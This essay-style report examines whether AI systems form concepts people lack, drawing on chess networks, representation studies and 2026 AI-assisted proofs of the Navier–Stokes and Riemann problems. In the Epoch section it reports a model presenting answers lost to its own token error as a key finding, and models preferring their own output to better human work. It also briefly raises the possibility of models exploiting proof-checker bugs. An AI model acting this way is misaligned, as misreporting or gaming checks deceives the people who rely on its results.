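Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to small movements that questioners made without noticing. Machine learning researchers use the name for networks that succeed by relying on an incidental pattern in their data. For example, a network might recognise a disease from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays.

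*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a network trained on a huge, poorly understood dataset might succeed by tracking features that hold for new cases but that no scientist has a concept for. Its predictions would then go beyond what scientists understand, and it probably couldn't provide an explanation of those features.

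Boge, a philosopher of science, credits such networks only with "functional concept proxies", parts that give them some of the abilities that concepts give people but break down in revealing ways. He thinks concepts must be revisable, work when their object is absent and combine freely, as when a dog can treat the same animal as a hunting partner one day and a threat another. KataGo's failure with rings fits his description of proxies well. The disagreement with the definition used here is mostly verbal, because what matters for discovery is that a network can predict new cases, and a proxy can let it do so.

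Boge's leading example is AlphaFold2. In a 2020 competition, two thirds of its predictions of protein shapes were as accurate as laboratory measurements. He quotes a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, who said that AlphaFold had not directly increased understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could usually tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known how to do. The network was evidently using something in the photographs that doctors had missed. This could be one new concept, or hundreds of slight differences that are useful only when added together.

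To tell the two kinds of Hans apart, researchers can test a network on data from other hospitals, instruments or laboratories, much as Pfungst tested the horse with questioners who didn't know the answers. A network that still succeeds is probably not relying on an accidental feature of its original data. The test doesn't reveal what the network is relying on, though, and the KataGo result shows that even very broad testing can miss a serious fault.

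### Should machine concepts match human ones?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that capable learners should end up with much the same concepts, an idea he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its pressure and temperature are enough to predict nearly all its effects on things around it. Wentworth expects many kinds of learner to find such summaries, because almost everything else about the air is irrelevant at a distance. He also thinks most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind.

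Wentworth and David Lorell have proved a version of this for two learners. Let X be the first thousand rolls of a loaded die and Y the next thousand. One learner has a concept A that accounts for everything X and Y have in common, so anyone who knows A learns nothing more about Y from seeing X. The other has a concept B that it can work out from X alone or from Y alone. In symbols, if X and Y are independent given A, and B = f(X) = g(Y), then

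H(B | A) = 0

where H(B | A) is the uncertainty about B that remains for someone who knows A. The proof is short. If B could still vary once A was fixed, seeing X would reveal B, and B would reveal something about Y, which A has ruled out. The die's bias very nearly meets both conditions, so learners who use it can translate between their concepts.

The proof assumes that both learners make the same predictions about X and Y. A grandmaster and AlphaZero make different predictions about who will win, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the grandmaster's concepts cover AlphaZero's. The proof also applies only to concepts that a learner can recover from separate parts of the world. This excludes patterns that show up in one place at a time, even though they may be useful.

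*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) makes the related claim that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks. The researchers compared image networks with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image network represented most similarly, did the same for its caption with the language model, and counted how many matched. Better language models matched the image networks more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

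Later results on whether models converge on similar representations are mixed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to translate between different models' representations of text without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the models organised text in unrelated ways. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores even by chance. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, though the networks still placed the same items close together.

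All these models learned from text and pictures that people had made, so they may agree because they had similar training data. AlphaZero is a cleaner test because it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. This is good evidence that machines converge on human concepts where those concepts already work well.

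Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a different conclusion about a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in several of its 18 layers. Their detection accuracy reached 85% in early layers but fell to 50–65% by layer 15. They describe the later layers as increasingly "alien".

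A more ordinary explanation for the drop is that a network may not need to keep a concept after using it to choose a move. The drop may also be specific to this network. Schut and colleagues ran a similar check on AlphaZero with concepts from the same set of expert-labelled positions, and their condition held for 92% of test cases in one of its late layers. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a network can evidently play well without losing human concepts.

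Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that scale will make machines' concepts match people's. They think the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but that it will widen as machines become superhuman. This is plausible, though machines can also gain skill by calculating more, without new concepts. The evidence for convergence doesn't count strongly against their view, since a machine can have nearly all of people's concepts and some others too.

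### New words for machine concepts

If machines have concepts that people lack, people will need a way to refer to them. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words. They argue that a familiar label encourages researchers to assume a machine's concept matches the human one when the match is only partial. For instance, a network's "sentiment" feature may differ from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has checked.

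Their method adds an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, they trained a word to make answers more varied. When prompted to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's model Gemma nearly always output 5 or 7. It had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied.

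That experiment taught a human concept to a machine. For the opposite direction, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to stand for whatever Gemma rated highly. Gemma wrote in an effusive style when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, but refused and warned about hazardous ingredients when asked for one that was extremely "not good". The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. People could learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but they could describe what they learned in ordinary English.

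Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description might replace a new word, though they argue that people need short words to combine ideas, as "houseboat" combines two. This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that existing vocabulary cannot express the concepts. People also don't learn a concept just by being given a word for it, and the researchers say that people may be able to refer to a machine's concept without understanding it.

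### Untaught or ungraspable

Hewitt and colleagues use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of things learners can do with help but not alone to explain which concepts are worth naming. Schut and colleagues chose champions because AlphaZero's concepts were most likely to fall within their zone. The zone moves as people learn. A medieval merchant couldn't have learned calculus in an afternoon, but might have learned it after a few years of algebra. So a lesson may fail only because the learner lacks an intermediate concept.

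Learning a concept must also mean more than carrying out a procedure. AlphaZero's network performs roughly 1.4 billion multiplications to assess one position, before any search. A person doing one per second without stopping would finish in about 45 years. They would arrive at the network's assessment but would be no better at judging the next position. People can follow any calculation this way, so if doing so counted as learning, they could learn every machine concept.

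If a machine reliably succeeds at a task and people repeatedly fail to learn how, that would be convincing evidence of a concept people can't grasp only if further conditions were met. The machine should succeed even on cases chosen to trick it. Another network should be able to learn the skill from a modest number of examples, which would suggest that the skill relies on a general pattern rather than a vast store of exceptions. The people who failed should have had different teachers and methods, and similar people should have learned other difficult concepts from the same teachers.

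The number of failures matters less than their variety. If a course had a 20% chance of success, 14 independent attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time. But 14 people failing the same badly designed course is little more evidence than one failure. The machine might teach better than people would, though getting a system to report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, is itself difficult.

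The case that a concept is beyond human understanding would be stronger if researchers could explain why people fail to learn it. The concept might depend on hundreds of features at once, each useless without the others, which is far more than anyone can keep in mind. Researchers could test this by simplifying the concept in stages and measuring how well each version predicts new cases. If accuracy fell gradually, people could learn a useful approximation, but if every version simple enough to learn failed to predict new cases, the concept would probably be beyond them. This test is harder to apply to a machine-written proof that nobody can yet follow, because mathematicians can often break a proof into steps they understand separately.

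The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve fall far short of this standard. If a lesson raised a player's chance of solving each puzzle from one in four to one in two, and the player tried four puzzles before it and four after, the player's score would still fail to rise about a third of the time. Across 13 concepts, that would produce four or five apparent failures even if the players had partly learned every one.

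## The mathematical results of 2026: new solutions and new ideas

Mathematics is a stricter test than the grandmasters' puzzles, because a proof checker can judge an answer independently of the system that produced it. AI systems solved a great many open problems in 2026, which they could not have done by only repeating known solutions. People now argue mainly about whether the proofs contain new ideas.

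### Navier–Stokes and the October release

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's models proved that it can if a suitable smooth force pushes the fluid from outside.

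In the same week, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on similar problems with a good deal of help from AI, released proofs of blowup for several related equations. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that they built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On the social network Mastodon, Tao (2026) described the strategy of repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each set of ripples until it dominates the flow, just in time for the next set.

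According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up this method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The dispute affects how original the models' work was, as well as who deserves credit. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the strategy and OpenAI's models carried it out. Even if OpenAI is right, its models may have started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work.

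On 6 October, OpenAI published many more results in 722 manuscripts. Reports give different totals because one problem can take several papers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the manuscripts as forming 372 families of related results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats *Quanta Magazine*'s figure of 377 results, which is probably a slightly different count of the families.

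The model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which included a Lean proof.

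One of the results concerns a question that David Hilbert asked in 1900. In 1970, mathematicians finished proving that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about solutions in fractions remained open. The obvious plan was to extend the 1970 result by finding equations that pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find them. The model's 62-page proof does not use such equations. A system that only repeated what people had written about the problem would have been more likely to keep trying the obvious plan.

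### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

Bernhard Riemann put forward his hypothesis in 1859, in a paper about prime numbers. He studied the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann thought it very probable that the real part is always exactly ½.

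The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spaced. Near a large number x, about one whole number in ln x is prime, and adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. Up to a trillion, the estimate is about 38,000 too high, out of 37.6 billion primes. The Riemann hypothesis means that the error never grows much faster than √x, which is a million here. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions, which determine, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

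Before October 2026, nobody had proved that any strip of fixed width between real parts 0 and 1 was free of zeros of the Riemann zeta function. One paper in OpenAI's release proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in estimates of the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). About 4 × 10⁹⁷ of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ are prime, and the new result puts the error in estimating that count below about 3 × 10⁸⁷. The full Riemann hypothesis would put it near 10⁵⁰. Leech and colleagues cite the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving so strong a result without the full hypothesis. They are less sure that the result is original, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

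Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes him as a serious number theorist and a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no paper. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), this was seven times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and only one file contained any comments. Alpöge had also generated a written version, but it was more than 250,000 pages long.

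Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to judge such code. People need to check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not an altered one, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) settled all four points within a day. The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

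Addressing the possibility of a bug in the proof checker took more work. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs that year, and that some people wondered whether a model might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. He had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. He had just created con-leche, a proof checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the volunteers ran it and several other checkers on Alpöge's code.

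Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an independently written checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a run of the same checker took under 28 minutes.

To do any of this, people had to understand the one-line statement and have good reason to trust the checkers, but they did not have to understand the proof. A Lean check also does not cover a written explanation published with the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A mathematician who read the written proof would therefore be studying an argument that Lean had not checked.

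### From Stepanov's polynomials to theta lifts

Alpöge says the proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for counting the solutions of equations. One example is y² = x³ + 2, where the two sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by 7. If x is 3, then x³ + 2 is 29, which leaves 1, so y can be 1 or 6. Going through all seven possible remainders for x gives eight solutions. With almost any other prime p in place of 7, the number of solutions is within 2√p of p. Mathematicians consider this a version of the Riemann hypothesis because, in both, a count that looks random differs from its expected value by at most about the square root of that value.

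Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions by using a polynomial. A polynomial of degree D that isn't zero everywhere has at most D zeros, and some of them may count more than once. For example, (x − 1)²(x − 4) has degree 3, and its zero at 1 counts twice, so it has multiplicity 2. If a polynomial has a zero of multiplicity M at each of N points, then

N × M ≤ D

so N is at most D/M. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero of high multiplicity at every x that gives a solution. The limit he obtained exceeds the expected number by roughly a constant times

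M + p/M

If p is about 10,000, this expression falls from about 10,000 at M = 1 to 1,010 at M = 10 and 200 at M = 100, then rises back to 1,010 at M = 1,000. The best choice is M = √p, which gives the square-root error.

The difficulty was finding an analogue of multiplicity for whole numbers. A polynomial has a double zero wherever both the polynomial and its slope are zero, but a number like 12 has no slope. Alpöge compared what he needed to differentiating whole numbers.

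He credits Claude with the key suggestion, which involves theta functions. These are sums such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, where the exponents are square numbers, and they have many symmetries that are not obvious from the formula. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. The output of one lift can be the input to the next, forming a chain. In the proof, each lift takes the place of one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed that for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should be √X lifts long, so a count up to a million uses a thousand lifts.

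In the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge expected the suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" Stepanov's balance between M and p/M also leads to a square root, so √X is a natural guess once somebody thinks of using lifts as multiplicity. Using lifts that way was probably the harder step. Mathematicians had known about theta lifts since the 1970s, but nobody seems to have replaced multiplicity with chains of them that grow longer as X increases.

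### Who contributed what

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might help. One starting point for the proof came from another company's model. His timeline begins on 6 October with an argument in OpenAI's release against Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that had troubled number theorists for about a century. He recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity.

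Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right place to try the same thing for the primes. He says Claude then moved well ahead of him, and tens of its suggestions left him in awe. They finished on 16 November. He admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later steps, and that he released the proof before he had learned it.

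This makes it more credible that Claude supplied those steps, since he could hardly have supplied them himself. But it also makes him a poor judge of whether a specialist would find them new. He may also be biased, because he works for the company that makes Claude and was describing the best few weeks of his career.

An August paper on the zeta function, Claude (2026), is more exact about who did what. It credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and Claude, the only author, with the argument and its verification. Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Nobody has published such a precise division of credit for the Riemann proof, and months of joint work may have made one impossible.

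### Not yet digested, or beyond understanding

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that 17 million lines of Lean would not satisfy mathematicians. He thought they would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this would probably take years.

On the day of the announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new AI-assisted proofs in order of how "digested" they were. The first was a human-readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can blow up with no outside force.

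Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations came next. Its strategy is broadly clear. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. Tao thought the proof still needed a proper write-up. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean, though he noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge about it.

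The evidence so far favours the view that people could digest the Riemann proof but haven't yet. Most of its length was not new mathematics. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that nobody had written in Lean before.

The code also shrank very quickly, according to figures in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026). Volunteers cut it from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million in six days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, replaced it with a rewritten proof of the same theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and a more readable one has about 300,000 lines plus explanatory comments. The short edition passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

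At the ratio of code to text in Alpöge's original, 76,000 lines would make a paper of about 1,300 pages. It could be longer, because Sernau's group wrote that edition to be as short as possible. But people have produced longer proofs. The classification of the finite simple groups took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and fills more than 10,000 pages.

Dehaye, who worked on the zeta function about fifteen years ago, was shocked that the proof used so many of the same ideas as his own work. This is good evidence that at least part of the proof uses concepts people already have. He also thought the short version was still not elegant. Two days after it appeared, more than 2,000 further changes had removed only 1.5% of the declarations that the final theorem needs, and he concluded that a much shorter proof would require a bigger idea.

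Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. The first version, a day after the announcement, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, then reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in terms of classical number theory. It works through the simplest case in full but does not prove the thirteen hypotheses. These gaps in the explanation don't affect the Lean proof.

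Judging by the guide, a number theorist can at least say what the main parts of the proof claim. The guide does not yet explain why those claims are true, and any new idea would probably be in that explanation. The shorter code doesn't explain it either, since a person could follow all 76,000 lines and be no better at the next problem. Still, people have had partial success in two weeks, and it would take a long and varied run of failures to suggest a concept that humans can't grasp.

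### Marcus's objections

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result truly amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, but argued that people were misinterpreting it. He thought AI could not have done it without Alpöge's guidance. He also stressed how much the work depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which hundreds of people or more had built over years. As far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that was of little use for anything else.

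Marcus may well be right that Claude needed Alpöge, since nobody has reported a model proving the hypothesis from a single prompt. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure even for the weaker result about zeros above 7/8. But a person who guides a machine does not become the author of its ideas. A supervisor who suggests a promising problem to a student does not get credit for the student's proof, though the supervisor may deserve credit for seeing that the problem was ready to be solved.

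Marcus's point about Lean is weaker as an argument about where the ideas came from. A proof checker can reject a wrong step, but it can't suggest using theta lifts. Mathlib can't have supplied the whole argument either, since Claude and Alpöge had to add many theories that it lacked. Those theories came from human papers and books, and Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Marcus is more convincing when he says quick formal checks are much harder to get in medicine, biology or business.

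Comparing Claude to Deep Blue also understates what happened. Claude is a general language model that chained theta lifts without being given a rule for doing so, while Deep Blue was built to play chess and evaluated positions using rules its programmers gave it.

Marcus was careful to say that he had heard of no new concepts "so far". On 22 November, hardly anyone could have known whether the proof contained any, because it was 17 million lines of almost uncommented code. The same caution applies to those who spoke of new ideas, since they had not had time to digest the proof either. The Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", and two number theorists told *Scientific American* what those ideas might make possible.

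That leaves the chain of theta lifts as the best specific evidence. It combines whole theories that already existed, and the combination gave people something they had lacked, a substitute for multiplicity that works for whole numbers. A defender of the data argument can call this recombination, but Andrew Wiles also proved Fermat's Last Theorem largely by connecting theories that other people had developed, and nobody says he only repeated their work. The Riemann proof refutes the claim that AI can only repeat known solutions and, unless Alpöge contributed much more than he says, the claim that recombination can't lead to anything important.

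One reply is that AI may have solved the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This is a fair worry about the October release, where the model failed on about nine problems in ten, but it is less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that for decades people had named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI. As recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s.

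The proof is also evidence against the criterion argument. Like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it uses concepts that the statement doesn't mention, and the theory of theta lifts did not exist in Riemann's time. But Claude and Alpöge were working on a question people had already asked.

### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Some mathematicians think this argument pays too much attention to solutions. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until it fitted into a textbook. The signatories fear that companies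 racing to settle questions will ruin good problems without passing on any ideas.

The declaration gives a good reason not to infer that a machine has learned new concepts just because it solved a problem. Solving a famous problem was a sign of insight because people had no other way to do it, but a machine may have other ways, such as making far more attempts or handling far longer calculations. The signatories don't claim that machines have no ideas, and they refer to "AI-conceived ideas", which they think would never become fully alive without mathematicians to develop them. Most of the declaration is about what AI companies should value, and people can agree with that part whatever they think machines can learn.

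Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) argued that the Navier–Stokes problem was valuable to mathematicians because working on it was likely to produce new methods. Whether solutions to the equations can blow up matters very little to engineers and weather forecasters, who already know how to calculate flows well enough. Tao worried that an AI solution could make the problem less useful as a source of further advances.

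In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that people understand mathematics only by actively working through it, so even a clear proof is only a small part of progress, and an impenetrable one is "barely progress at all". He finds current models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. He grants that the solutions may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas", but complains that finding those ideas can be an awful job that earns less credit than solving the problem did.

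Cohn compares this with Shinichi Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers. Even if Mochizuki's proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had little of the impact one would hope for. So people can also produce mathematics that others have not yet understood. The Riemann proof has one advantage over Mochizuki's, which is that mathematicians already know it is correct and can study it without fear of wasting years on a mistake.

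On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. The draft had errors, but it was written for people to understand, unlike Alpöge's code, which was correct but which nobody could read.

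De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, call a proof logical if a machine can check it and intelligible if it gives people ideas they can grasp and use. They think a real solution needs both qualities, so they deny that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, even though its answer was certain. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "solve". In this report, the answer counts as a new result whether or not anybody understands the proof, and their distinction explains why a new result need not give people a new concept.

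They also object that, besides solving problems, mathematicians develop concepts and theories, ask questions and connect distant fields. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Aaronson, who wrote after the September announcement that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Even if he is right, people could still be needed for the other work.

### Definitions and theories that began with a machine

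The best evidence that a machine can do some of that work would be a definition or theory, rather than a proof, that the machine originated and mathematicians adopted for their own purposes. Several results from 2026 come close. The May refutation of Erdős's conjecture introduced some small abstractions, according to Mullainathan. The October paper on zeros above 7/8 contains a new sieve, a method of counting by elimination. Four other papers in the release build on that paper, but OpenAI's model wrote those too.

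People have also begun to use machine-made arguments. Within days, Alpöge used the argument against Siegel zeros as a starting point for the Riemann proof. On 19 October, less than two weeks after the release, Tao posted a sketch of a proof that Siegel zeros don't exist. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026), he invited people to try such arguments on an older problem. Gauss had listed nine number systems of a certain kind in which every number factors into primes in only one way, and mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that there is no tenth. A tenth would have been closely connected with a Siegel zero, so people can study how the new arguments work in a case where they already know the answer. Tao wanted AI to add to human understanding in this way, not replace it.

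All of these are methods of proof. As of early December 2026, mathematicians don't seem to have adopted any definition or theory that originated with a machine. This is only weak evidence that machines can't produce one. OpenAI gave its model problems to solve, and a system can solve a problem without naming or generalising the ideas it uses. New concepts from people also spread slowly, and the papers had been public for only two months. Still, there were hundreds of papers, and an obviously useful definition in one of them might have attracted attention by now.

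Cohn gives an example of adoption. Maryna Viazovska solved a problem he had worked on for years, and her solution opened up many lines of research to which he and others could contribute. The chain of theta lifts may open up research in the same way. Alpöge expects the method to prove a still more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, but the problems are so closely related that this would be little evidence of how widely the idea applies. It would be stronger evidence if mathematicians extracted a general notion of multiplicity for whole numbers and used it on problems unrelated to zeta functions. People would then have learned a new concept from a machine, although Alpöge would deserve part of the credit.

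## Where people cannot state or cannot check what counts as success

Claude and Alpöge were answering a question people had asked in 1859, and they had a proof checker to check the answer. Much intellectual work has neither advantage. Nobody has written down what makes a research question worth asking, so developers have no rule for scoring a system's choice of questions. In other work, people can say what they want, such as a true answer, but the system may know more about the subject than the people scoring it.

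### Doing a research group's work

Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, has tested models on the work its staff do. In the October version, six models tried 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

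Epoch graded the models' results against a list of what it expects from its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

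In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

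That last fault matters most for discovery. Gwern's daydreaming loop, for instance, would fail if the judging model selected a weak idea because a model had written it.

The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark results suggests that the companies' training methods make a difference. Fable's average also rose by 17 points between the two rounds, though the tasks may not have been identical. Neither fact fits well with a fixed limit on what machines can do without a verifier. Some criteria are also unwritten partly because nobody has tried to write them down. Epoch had to write down much of its standard to run the test, and a developer could now train a model on a list like that.

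### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) isolated the judgement of which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to such questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal received scores from four of them, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

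Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After a discussion, they matched 68% of the time, counting only judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about which techniques would work, or from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

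The final benchmark contains only the clearest cases, 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

They tested 19 models. Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and the rest were within the range that chance would produce. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing at random would do as well about half the time. But Fable rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and Astra scored below it.

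Fable agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models saw instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they gave the question a lot of weight anyway. Hiding it raised their accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Developers train models to follow prompts, so the models may have judged the proposals by that standard despite instructions to use another. If so, this is a small example of what the criterion argument predicts.

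Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. When Baig and colleagues read the reasons the models gave, they found crude rules of thumb, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, readers fairly objected that the human judges had discussed their judgements before these became the standard, while the models worked alone. One author agreed that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Another reader estimated that the judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is too little for a considered opinion.

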